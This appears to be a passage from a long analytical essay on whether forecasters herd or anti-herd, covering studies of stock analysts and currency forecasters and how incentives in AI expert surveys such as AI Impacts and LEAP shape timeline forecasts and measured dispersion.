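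Analysts also recommend whether to buy or sell a stock. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices move more when an analyst moves a recommendation away from the consensus than when they move it towards the consensus. They infer that investors know analysts herd, and so treat a move away from the consensus as more informative. Analysts at larger brokerages were more likely to herd, as were those who followed stocks with little difference between analysts' recommendations.

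Reveley et al., in *Analyst herding*, also found herding in analysts' target prices for British stocks. It was more prominent when volatility and uncertainty were lower. They consider their results more consistent with behavioural explanations than with conflicts of interest or concern for reputation. If they are right, analysts may conform without weighing the effect on their careers, which makes it harder to assume that they strategically manipulate the average, as the panel-size test requires.

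### Forecasters of currencies and the economy

Studies of other professional forecasters more often point towards anti-herding. In the European Central Bank working paper *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt examined forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. Most of the forecasters worked for investment banks.

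Allayioti and Garratt's results depended on the test. When they checked whether forecasters revised towards the current consensus, they found signs of herding in 86% of cases. But the current consensus already contains that month's news, to which everyone is reacting. When they used an earlier consensus instead, the figure fell to 44%. A third test, based on forecast errors, found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and anti-herding in most of the rest. Forecasters also tended to revise too far, especially at longer horizons. This tendency was statistically significant for one of the nine currencies in one-month forecasts and for all nine in six-month forecasts. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that forecasters differ mostly because of their own views and errors, and that herding is not a robust feature of the market.

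The study also tested the common belief that people copy others more when they are uncertain. Herding varied little with a wide range of uncertainty measures, including market volatility, geopolitical risk and uncertainty about economic policy.

The number of people forecasting the pound in their data varied from 9 to 70. With r = 0.5 and both precisions at 1, dispersion should fall by 6% as the panel grows over that range. But the panel tended to be larger from 2005 onwards, and currency markets changed over the same decades, so a trend in dispersion could come from either. The panel-size test needs something like a merger, which changes the panel for reasons unrelated to the market.

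The evidence on inflation and growth forecasts is also divided. Gemmi and Valchev found a bias among professional forecasters that suggests a wish to stand apart. Satopää and colleagues applied their model to surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and estimated that experts put about 19% of their effort into making similar forecasts. They also estimated that herding rose from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. A study of only the crisis could therefore reach a different conclusion from a study of the years before it, even with the same forecasters and method.

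### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement is about what "herding" means. Meade and Driver, who studied forecasts of British economic growth from 1997 to 2019, argue that the term's vagueness makes it hard to test for herding and to judge which tests can identify it. The studies above measured how dispersion responds to panel size, how forecasters weight their evidence, how they revise their forecasts, and how investors react to them. The same group of forecasters could pass some of these tests and fail others. Random noise in individual forecasts can also make honest forecasters look like herders in some tests.

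Real differences in incentives probably explain some of it too. Earnings analysts depend on the goodwill of the companies they cover, and Hong and Kacperczyk cite evidence that their careers depend on both optimism and relative accuracy. Currency forecasters have no such company to please. A currency forecaster at a bank may gain more from a distinctive view that clients remember, which is Allayioti and Garratt's explanation for anti-herding. A finding about one profession is therefore weak evidence about another unless we know what the other's members are rewarded for.

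Few researchers have followed up the panel-size test itself. IDEAS lists only one work that cites the working-paper version of *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, Keppo and Satopää's *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (2024). They model forecasters who have partly overlapping information and care about both their own error and their distance from the others' forecasts. They estimate the degree of herding directly from the forecasts, so the panel size does not need to change.

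## Do AI experts gain by agreeing or by standing apart?

An AI researcher may fill in an anonymous survey, sit on a paid panel, enter a forecasting contest and give an interview in the same year. Her incentive to agree with other forecasters differs each time. A reader therefore has to work out r, the weight on the average, separately for each setting, from who sees the forecast and what they reward.

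### Anonymous surveys

The research group AI Impacts runs the survey that Grace and colleagues reported. According to the group's *FAQ*, in 2023 its staff wrote individually to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work, regardless of their answers. Respondents did not see one another's forecasts, and most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of them.

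Respondents to this survey could not earn money or admiration by being near the others or far from them, so r was probably close to zero. But r is a share, and respondents had no financial reason to be accurate either, so small motives could have a large effect on it. If a researcher cares a little about being right and equally little about not being an outlier, her r is 0.5, the same as for an analyst whose career depends heavily on both. People who keep unusual opinions to themselves at work may do the same out of habit in an anonymous survey, which would raise r. Others like to think of themselves as independent, which lowers it.

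The 2023 invitation linked to the results of the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the abstract of the 2016 paper covers only when AI will reach various milestones. The 2016 survey put human-level AI at 2061, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A respondent who followed the link and moved toward 2061 because it seemed well informed was treating it as a public signal, which is compatible with r = 0. The 2023 respondents gave a date of 2047, so the old figures can't have done much to keep their forecasts from changing.

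Delphi panels are anonymous too, but their members know that the organisers want a consensus. A member who holds out may feel that she is delaying everyone, which would make r positive. Experts also drop out of Delphi studies, and if those who leave are mostly those who disagree with the group, the spread of answers will shrink even though nobody has changed their mind.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute pays its panel

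*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of the same name, known as LEAP. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year for answering every survey, or $166.67 a survey. Superforecasters receive $83.33 a survey and members of the public $8.

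The Institute also awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a panellist thinks an event has a 30% chance and everyone else says 50%. If she reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 50% like the others, it is 0.25. Her score doesn't depend on the others' answers, so r is zero under this rule.

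The way the Institute turns scores into prizes could change that. Murphy and colleagues point out that large prizes for the top performers can lead people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe. They left the full prize rules for a later update, so the size of this effect in LEAP is uncertain. The Institute also gives prizes for the best written explanations, judged by people and language models, and keeps the criteria secret so that panellists can't game them. A panellist who suspects that the judges like original arguments has a mild reason to stand apart.

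Panellists answer a new question before they can see anyone else's forecast. But the Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat some questions each year, and by then panellists can know what the others said. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, almost the same as the experts' first average of 7.86. The experts' average rose to 8.06.

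The gap between superforecasters and experts halved, as it would if superforecasters wanted their forecasts to be close to the experts'. But they may have been responding to the same nine months of AI news as the experts, or have learned from the experts' reasoning. The experts also moved away from the superforecasters' earlier average, which a general wish to agree would not explain.

LEAP's rules also remove some private evidence, as several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. Employees of leading AI companies make up only 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the people invited. The remaining forecasts rest more heavily on public signals, so they would be closer together even if nobody herded.

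### Questions that the panel itself will settle

Many of the most important questions about AI have no agreed measurement that could settle them. In its spring 2026 survey, the Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it does happen, a date of 2050. The median expert's forecast put half of the probability between 2039 and 2065.

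This is intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later opinion settles the question. Murphy and colleagues use "intersubjective" more narrowly, for methods that score people against one another's forecasts, and say they used no such methods in the first three surveys.

The two have different effects on forecasters. Let P be the year in which most panellists will agree that AGI exists. A panellist who wants to be right about the AGI question minimises the expected value of

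(a − P)²

whereas a herding forecaster adds a penalty for distance from ā, the average of today's forecasts. Suppose an expert expects AGI in 2040 and thinks it will take most of the panel five years to accept that it has arrived. Her best answer is 2045, even if everyone else currently says 2060. If they turn out to be wrong, they will change their minds, and what they say then is what counts.

Today's forecasts still give her evidence about how the panel will judge. Panel members who now say 2060 may be sceptics who will be slow to accept that any system is AGI, so she might reasonably allow them ten years instead of five and answer 2050. Her answer moves toward the consensus only because she is predicting the people who formed it. An observer who compared her answer with her own date for AGI would mistake this for herding.

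The link between P and the truth is also weaker than it looks. Where outside data are missing, Murphy and colleagues plan to have panellists estimate the true value on the resolution date, and they expect to base payment for these estimates on other people's answers. If that method rewarded agreement, the panellists who decide whether AGI exists would have a reason to conform. The Institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years from June 2025, so a panellist who answers 2050 has little reason to expect an accuracy prize for it, and the AGI question may in practice be closer to an unpaid survey than to a scored forecast.

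A prediction about the panel can easily be mistaken for a prediction about AI, as an earlier question shows. The first LEAP survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress to 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), criticised the question, mainly because even the slow scenario was so ambitious that it could skew the answers. A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, then analysed the mismatch between the question and the report.

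Suppose a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. He expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, the figures titotal uses for a panel that is fairly reliable but leans toward "rapid". His best estimate of the percentage who will choose it is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. Conversely, if every expert had reasoned this way, an average answer of 23% would mean that they gave rapid progress only a 4% chance.

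Experts' answers also differ less when they predict the panel than when they predict AI progress. Under the same two assumptions, an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should answer 27% for the panel, and one who gives it a 60% chance should answer 62%. Their answers are 35 points apart instead of 50, even though neither expert gains by agreeing with the other.

Many respondents may not have done this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers are probably respondents' own probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can now tell which ones.

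The Institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that even a stubborn expert who will always say "rapid" can usefully predict what colleagues will say. titotal replies that a single number cannot separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel, and suggests asking for both. The 2026 AGI question avoids confusing a percentage of people with a probability, but the Institute's heading for the result was that most experts expect AGI before 2100, although they had been asked what the panel would agree on.

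### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is designed to make r positive. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes it for questions that nobody can check, such as the effects of policies that governments never adopt. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two separate teams, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

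In their model, a forecaster who reports f loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e)

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the others' forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of the effort e that she puts into research. The weight on the average is therefore r = π/(α + π). If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, r is 0.75.

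Karger and colleagues still expect accurate forecasts. In the model, each forecaster has one piece of evidence, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, and more effort makes it more precise. The value it indicates is her best guess of both the truth and the others' average, because their evidence scatters around the same truth. She therefore reports that value whether she wants to be right or to match the others. Without a prize, she would have little reason to work on a question that no one will ever settle, so offering one makes her work harder and the average of the forecasts more precise.

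This argument depends on the forecasters having no public signal. In the earlier notation, A is zero, so the weight on private evidence is 1 for any r below 1. AI forecasters, however, share a great deal of public evidence. In the earlier example of a large panel whose public and private signals were equally precise, an r of 0.5 raised the typical error of the consensus from 5 years to 6.7. The prize could make up for this by getting forecasters to do more research, but they would have to double the precision of their private evidence to bring the error back to 5 years.

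The other danger is that forecasters agree on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it, however little thought went into it. They can avoid this if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same figure.

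That second belief is hard to hold about AI. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Bob could work hard on such a question and still have no idea what answer Anna would give.

Forecasters rewarded for matching another team's forecast may also leave out what only they know. Someone who has read an obscure article in a foreign language does better to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams would not solve the problem for an AI company's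 employee who has used an unreleased model, because the other team would have almost no chance of learning about it. She would earn more by forecasting as if the model did not exist.

Karger and colleagues ran the first of their two studies in June 2021. In it, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, whose true values would be known by the end of the month. They were randomly assigned to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcome, in another to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group to people drawn at random. The table gives scores in standard deviations from the control group's average, which a few very bad forecasters raised. Lower scores are better.

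| Prizes awarded for | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck (control) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |

The group that predicted the superforecasters' answers made best guesses as accurate as those of the group that predicted the outcome. It did slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03), and both groups beat the control group. But the superforecasters were competing on accuracy, and the outcome would be known within weeks. So the experiment tested whether people can be paid to predict well-informed forecasters who are trying to be right, not what happens when two teams predict each other and no outcome will ever show whether they were right.

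The second study came closer to that. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many American Covid deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, and Karger and colleagues paid each person more the smaller the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median. The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

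Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. It is weaker evidence that the answers were right, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news. The forecasters' median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the reported figure was just under 379,000. Afterwards, 19 of them completed an anonymous questionnaire. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes had not, with their reports differing from their beliefs by 15% on average. These seven answers are rare direct evidence that forecasters rewarded for agreement sometimes report something other than their beliefs, although the differences were small and the reasons varied.

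The panel-size test would probably miss it, because the other team's median does not include the forecaster's own answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity. Later that year, experts and superforecasters answered such questions about AI and other dangers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The recommendation alone does not establish that the tournament's organisers paid people this way, so anyone reading its forecasts as independent opinions should first check how they were scored.

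Other methods use people's predictions of each other without rewarding agreement. In choice matching, which Murphy and colleagues list as a possibility for LEAP, each person picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. A person's score depends partly on how accurate the predictions were among people who picked the same answer. Under certain assumptions, a person does best by picking the answer they believe, even if it is unpopular.

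### Reputations and contests

People who forecast under their own names can gain or lose reputation, and economists have two opposing theories of how this affects their forecasts. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) imagine managers who are either skilled or unskilled, though nobody knows which. Skilled managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they see the same truth, while unskilled ones choose more or less at random, so agreeing with a colleague is a sign of skill. If both are wrong, observers can blame bad luck, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent. The second manager to decide may therefore copy the first even when her own evidence points the other way. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, finds a similar incentive for stock analysts, especially those of lower ability.

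*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) instead considers the publicity a forecaster gets for being the only one who is right. Suppose ten people all believe that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 60% in the 2040s and 20% in the 2050s. If all ten say the 2040s, each has a 60% chance of a tenth of the credit, an expected share of 6%. Anyone who switched to the 2030s would have a 20% chance of all of it. They stop switching when two people say the 2030s, six the 2040s and two the 2050s, because everyone's expected share is then 10%. A survey of the ten would show wide disagreement, even though they all believe the same thing.

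With only two forecasters, both would say the 2040s, because half of 60% is more than 20%. The spread of answers would therefore grow with panel size, as the panel-size test predicts for people who gain by standing apart.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want to win a contest with forecasters who want to seem well informed. Those in a winner-take-all contest exaggerate their private evidence. Those who want to seem well informed gain by shading their answers only if their audience assumes the answers are honest. An audience that expects shading will discount what they say, and they end up giving vague forecasts instead of shaded ones. "Short timelines" may be a vague forecast of this kind.

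Both theories assume that the audience eventually finds out who was right. The audience can check a public forecast about the end of this year within months, so an expert can hope to gain from a bold one. An expert who names 2050 will probably be judged for decades on how reasonable the date sounds next to other people's, which should push r up. But a startling forecast can win attention immediately, whether or not it comes true, which pushes r down. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the expert needs colleagues' respect or the public's attention.

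Some motives don't depend on what other forecasters predict. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with the heads of leading AI companies, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. A company head who is raising money may gain from predicting an early date. That would bias the forecast, but it would not be herding or anti-herding.

In contests with many questions, incentives can even push contestants in different directions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses contests in which the best total score wins the whole prize. With a single yes-or-no question and two contestants, both exaggerate. If one contestant knows that the true chance is 30% and the other knows nothing and believes 50%, the informed one should report 0%, and the other should toss a coin to choose between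 0% and 100%. The informed contestant then wins 60% of the time.

When there are many questions, a contestant who is far ahead should instead move her forecasts toward her rivals'. Suppose she knows the true probability of each event, always 10% or 90%, and her rivals say 50% to everything. Monroe and colleagues show that with 32 questions or more, she improves her chances of winning by moving her forecasts 20 points toward theirs, to 30% or 70%. Her expected score falls, but it becomes less variable, which protects her lead. The weaker contestants have reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. The best forecaster in such a contest may therefore look like a herder and the worst like independent thinkers, and a single r for the whole panel would describe neither.

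### Whom forecasters trust

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, named, in order, the three people whose views on AI timelines they defer to most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the order.

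Several of the most trusted people relied on similar assumptions, which is why the organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together. Respondents who named different people may therefore have been relying on much the same argument.

This is deference, because the respondents were saying whose judgement they trust. A user who adopts Cotra's date would give the same date in private, and he gains nothing when other people agree with it. In the model, his r is zero and his evidence now partly overlaps with that of her other followers, which creates a separate problem for the panel-size test. To show strategic herding, the organisers would have needed evidence that people privately believed one date and gave another.

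Anyone who saw the forum post could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not represent even the forums' users, and they don't represent AI researchers in general. People who had thought hard about timelines may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the number who named themselves. Respondents ranked up to three names without saying how much weight each carried. They also had to decide for themselves how closely someone must check another person's argument before the conclusion counts as their own.

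## Can AI expert surveys reveal a panel-size effect?

If AI researchers play the forecasting game with a weight of 0.5 on the average, and their evidence stays the same as the panel grows, the dispersion of their forecasts should fall. Whether a survey could measure this fall is a statistical question. The best data come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the series that produced the 2047 forecast. AI Impacts has run it four times with almost identical questions.

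| Survey | Respondents | People who answered a particular question |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 on the priority of AI safety research |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 on the priority of AI safety research; 149 on extinction risk |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 on high-level machine intelligence; 774 on full automation of labour; 1,321 on extinction risk; about 250 on each of 39 tasks |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 1,489 on three versions of the extinction question combined |

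High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most of the counts up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake.

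The right-hand column gives the panel sizes that matter for the test.

### Why large panels cannot show the effect

If both signals have a precision of 1 and r = 0.5, the standard deviation across forecasters is 1/(2 + k), where k = ((n − 1)/n)². For 352 respondents, k is 0.9943 and the standard deviation is 0.3340. For 2,778 respondents, k is 0.9993 and the standard deviation is 0.3334. A roughly eightfold increase in panel size lowers the standard deviation by 0.17%.

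A standard deviation estimated from n normally distributed answers has a typical error of 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value. That is 3.8% for 352 people and 1.3% for 2,778, so the difference between the two panels' standard deviations has an error of about 4%, roughly 24 times the panel-size effect. AI Impacts would have to ask both panels about 4,600 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

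A stronger wish to agree would not help much either. However close r is to 1, dispersion in this game can fall by no more than 0.5% between these two panel sizes. Each of the 352 people already has a weight of less than 0.3% in the average, so a larger panel can barely reduce their influence on it.

Panels for single questions are smaller, but still too large to reveal the effect. The general question on extinction risk had 149 respondents in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023. The predicted fall in spread is 0.4%, too small to detect with an error of about 6%.

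Because questions are assigned at random within a single survey, the 250 people who forecast a given task should have the same kind of evidence as the 1,714 who forecast HLMI. Kim, Kim and Shim needed brokerage mergers to get a similar comparison. But the predicted fall in dispersion from 250 people to 1,714 is only 0.2%, and the two groups forecast different things, which is likely to change dispersion by far more.

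### What small panels could show

As panel size increases from five to thirty, k rises from 0.64 to 0.93 and the standard deviation falls from 0.379 to 0.341, a drop of 10%.

The errors are also much larger in small panels. On any one question, the estimated standard deviation has an error of 1/√8, or 35%, for a panel of five and 1/√58, or 13%, for a panel of thirty. The error in the comparison is √(0.35² + 0.13²), or about 38%. The gap to be detected is about 10.6% (10.0% measured from the smaller panel, 11.1% from the larger).

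The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its error. The square root of the number of questions must then be 2.8 × 37.7/10.6, or about 10, so the researcher needs about 100 questions. With 50 questions, the effect would be twice its error, the standard used for the companies in the merger table, but the study would miss a real effect about half the time.

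All of this assumes forecasters care as much about being near the average as about being right. If r were 0.2, the drop in dispersion would be 3.3% and the researcher would need about 1,000 questions.

The questions also have to be independent, and they aren't if the same people answer all of them. Someone who expects fast progress will give early dates for most tasks. If a panel of five happens to include two such people and three sceptics, its answers will be widely spread on nearly every question, and asking more questions will not average this out. With new people for each question, 100 questions would require 3,500 respondents, more than any of the four surveys had.

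A better design would put one question to many small panels. With 175 panels of five and 24 panels of thirty, the estimates for the two panel sizes would be about equally precise. The study would have the same 80% chance of detecting the effect with about 1,600 people, slightly fewer than forecast HLMI in 2023. The organisers would assign people to panels at random, tell them how many others were in their panel, and promise to publish its average. But respondents would also need to care how far they were from that average, and an anonymous survey gives them little reason to.

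The small panels that exist are too few to be useful. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, groups of forecasters gave dates for an advanced AI system that could pass a demanding set of tests. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results:

| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
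| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Domain experts | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

The game predicts that dispersion will fall by 5% as the panel size rises from nine people to 34, but the estimate from nine people has an error of 25%. The groups also differ in the kinds of people they include and in their views, and they discussed their forecasts in teams over four months.

The intervals in the last column come from each forecaster's own 5th and 95th percentiles, so they show how unsure a typical forecaster was, not how much forecasters differed from one another. If everyone in a group gave 2046 with the same wide interval, the group would have no dispersion.

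### Years, logarithms and percentiles

These calculations treat forecasts as normally distributed, but real forecasts of AI timelines, measured in years, are far from normal. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers to the 2023 survey, which give the number of years people thought it would take to reach a 50% chance of each milestone.

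| | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| Full automation of labour | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |

About 860 people answered the HLMI question in this form, so a mean of 1,310 years implies that their answers add up to about 1.1 million years. Nearly all of that total must come from a few enormous answers. If it came from a single respondent, the standard deviation would be nearly 40,000 years, but without that respondent it would probably be a few dozen years.

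The mean for full automation has a simpler explanation, which is how the researchers handled answers such as "never". In 2023, they replaced these answers with 100 million years, so three of them among the roughly 390 people who answered would by themselves produce a mean of about 775,000 years. In 2022, they had used the latest year that anyone else gave. The standard deviation in years could therefore change enormously between the two surveys even if the answers were the same in both.

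A larger panel is also more likely to include someone who says "never" or a million years, so the standard deviation in years tends to be higher in larger panels. A researcher using the panel-size test would mistake this for anti-herding.

Taking logarithms removes much of this skew, because it compares forecasts by their ratios instead of their differences. For HLMI, the 15th percentile is 13 years below the median and the 85th is 30 years above it. But the median is 2.9 times the 15th percentile and the 85th is 2.5 times the median, so the logarithms are much closer to the symmetrical shape the model assumes.

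Measuring the spread in log years also corrects for forecast dates getting closer. Portfolio reports that the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the one fielded in late 2024. If every forecast had shrunk in that proportion, the spread in years would have fallen by 60% while the panel grew from 352 to 1,580 respondents. That would look like severe herding, but the spread in log years would not have changed.

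Even the standard deviation of log years is sensitive to extreme answers. One "never" among 860 people, coded as 100 million years, would raise it by about 14%, and an answer of zero years has no logarithm.

The most reliable measure of spread is the ratio of the 85th percentile to the 15th, which is 7.1 for HLMI and 10 for full automation. This ratio doesn't depend on how researchers code "never", provided that fewer than 15% of people give that answer. The middle 70% of answers span 180 years for full automation and 43 years for HLMI, so the range for full automation is more than four times as wide. In log years, it is only 17% wider.

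Though reliable, the percentile range needs about 1.8 times as many respondents as the standard deviation to be equally precise if log answers are normally distributed. People also answer in round numbers, so a percentile can stay the same for years and then jump. If the 85th percentile for HLMI moved from 50 years to 40, the log range would shrink by 11%, more than the effect predicted between panels of five and thirty.

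The measured spread also depends on the formula. The next table shows the average result of each of three common calculations for the conformists with r = 0.5 and both precisions equal to 1.

| Panel size (n) | Variance, dividing by n − 1 | Variance, dividing by n | Gap between lowest and highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.099 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.115 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 1.10 |
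| 100 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 1.68 |
| Limit | 0.111 | 0.111 | None |

Only the first calculation shows the steady fall that the game predicts. Dividing by n makes these conformists look like contrarians in small panels, and using the gap between the lowest and highest forecast makes them look like contrarians at every panel size.

Charts can cause the opposite mistake. In the published chart of HLMI forecasts, the shaded band around the average shows how precisely the survey measures that average. The band would halve in width if the panel quadrupled and the disagreement stayed the same, so a thinner band in 2023 than in 2022 doesn't show that the experts drew together as the panel grew. Grace and colleagues warn about this in their caption. Adamczewski calculates that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart, and recommends showing the middle half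 of the forecasts instead.

Questions that ask for a probability avoid absurdly long timelines, but their answers can't go below 0% or above 100%. When respondents estimated the chance of full automation within 10 years, the 15th percentile was 0% and the 85th was 10%. For 50 years, they were 0% and 60%. The range was six times as wide at the longer horizon because the 10-year answers were bunched near zero, so spreads in percentage points are comparable between two surveys only if their typical answers are similar.

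### Separating the question framings

AI Impacts words its timing questions in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one of them for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI).

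The two framings produced different forecasts, though they should agree. The median answer was 20 years when people gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, but 30% when they gave the chance of HLMI within 20 years. After the researchers combined the answers within each framing, a 50% chance was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing.

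A researcher who pooled the two groups would mistake the effect of this difference in wording for disagreement between experts. If the log forecasts in each group are as spread out as the raw HLMI answers, and one group's typical forecast is twice as many years away as the other's, pooling raises the standard deviation of log years by about 6.5%. That is roughly 40 times the fall the game predicts when the panel grows from 352 to 2,778 respondents. The researcher should calculate the spread within each framing. Respondents were assigned to framings at random, so the two groups are comparable.

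This is harder for the fixed-years framing because its answers are probabilities. To turn them into dates, AI Impacts fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly. Adamczewski found that where the fit was poor, the curve tended to match two answers and miss the third. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The choice of curve made little difference to the combined forecast, but errors that cancel in an average can still distort a measure of spread. The raw answers to the fixed-probabilities question are better for this purpose because they need no curve.

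The difference between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still. In the 2024 survey, the forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. The gap also appeared in the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it.

Adamczewski combines the two questions because he thinks readers will remember only one headline. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. In his analysis, the middle half of experts gave a probability between 1% and 60% that automation of all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048. He acknowledges that some of this range comes from the questions' wording, so one might call expert opinion unstable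 instead of divided. Combining the questions may be reasonable for a headline, but not for the panel-size test.

For full automation, a single number may not describe the spread of answers, even within one question framing. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The forecasting game produces only one cluster, because everyone's evidence scatters around the same truth. The standard deviation of two clusters mostly reflects how many people are in each and how far apart they are.

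### Comparing one survey with the next

The researchers have published the anonymised answers from 2022 and 2023, so anyone could calculate the 85th-to-15th percentile ratio for each framing in both years. Adamczewski's percentiles cover only 2023. For one question on the long-run effects of HLMI, the published averages are enough to put limits on a different measure, the average distance from the median.

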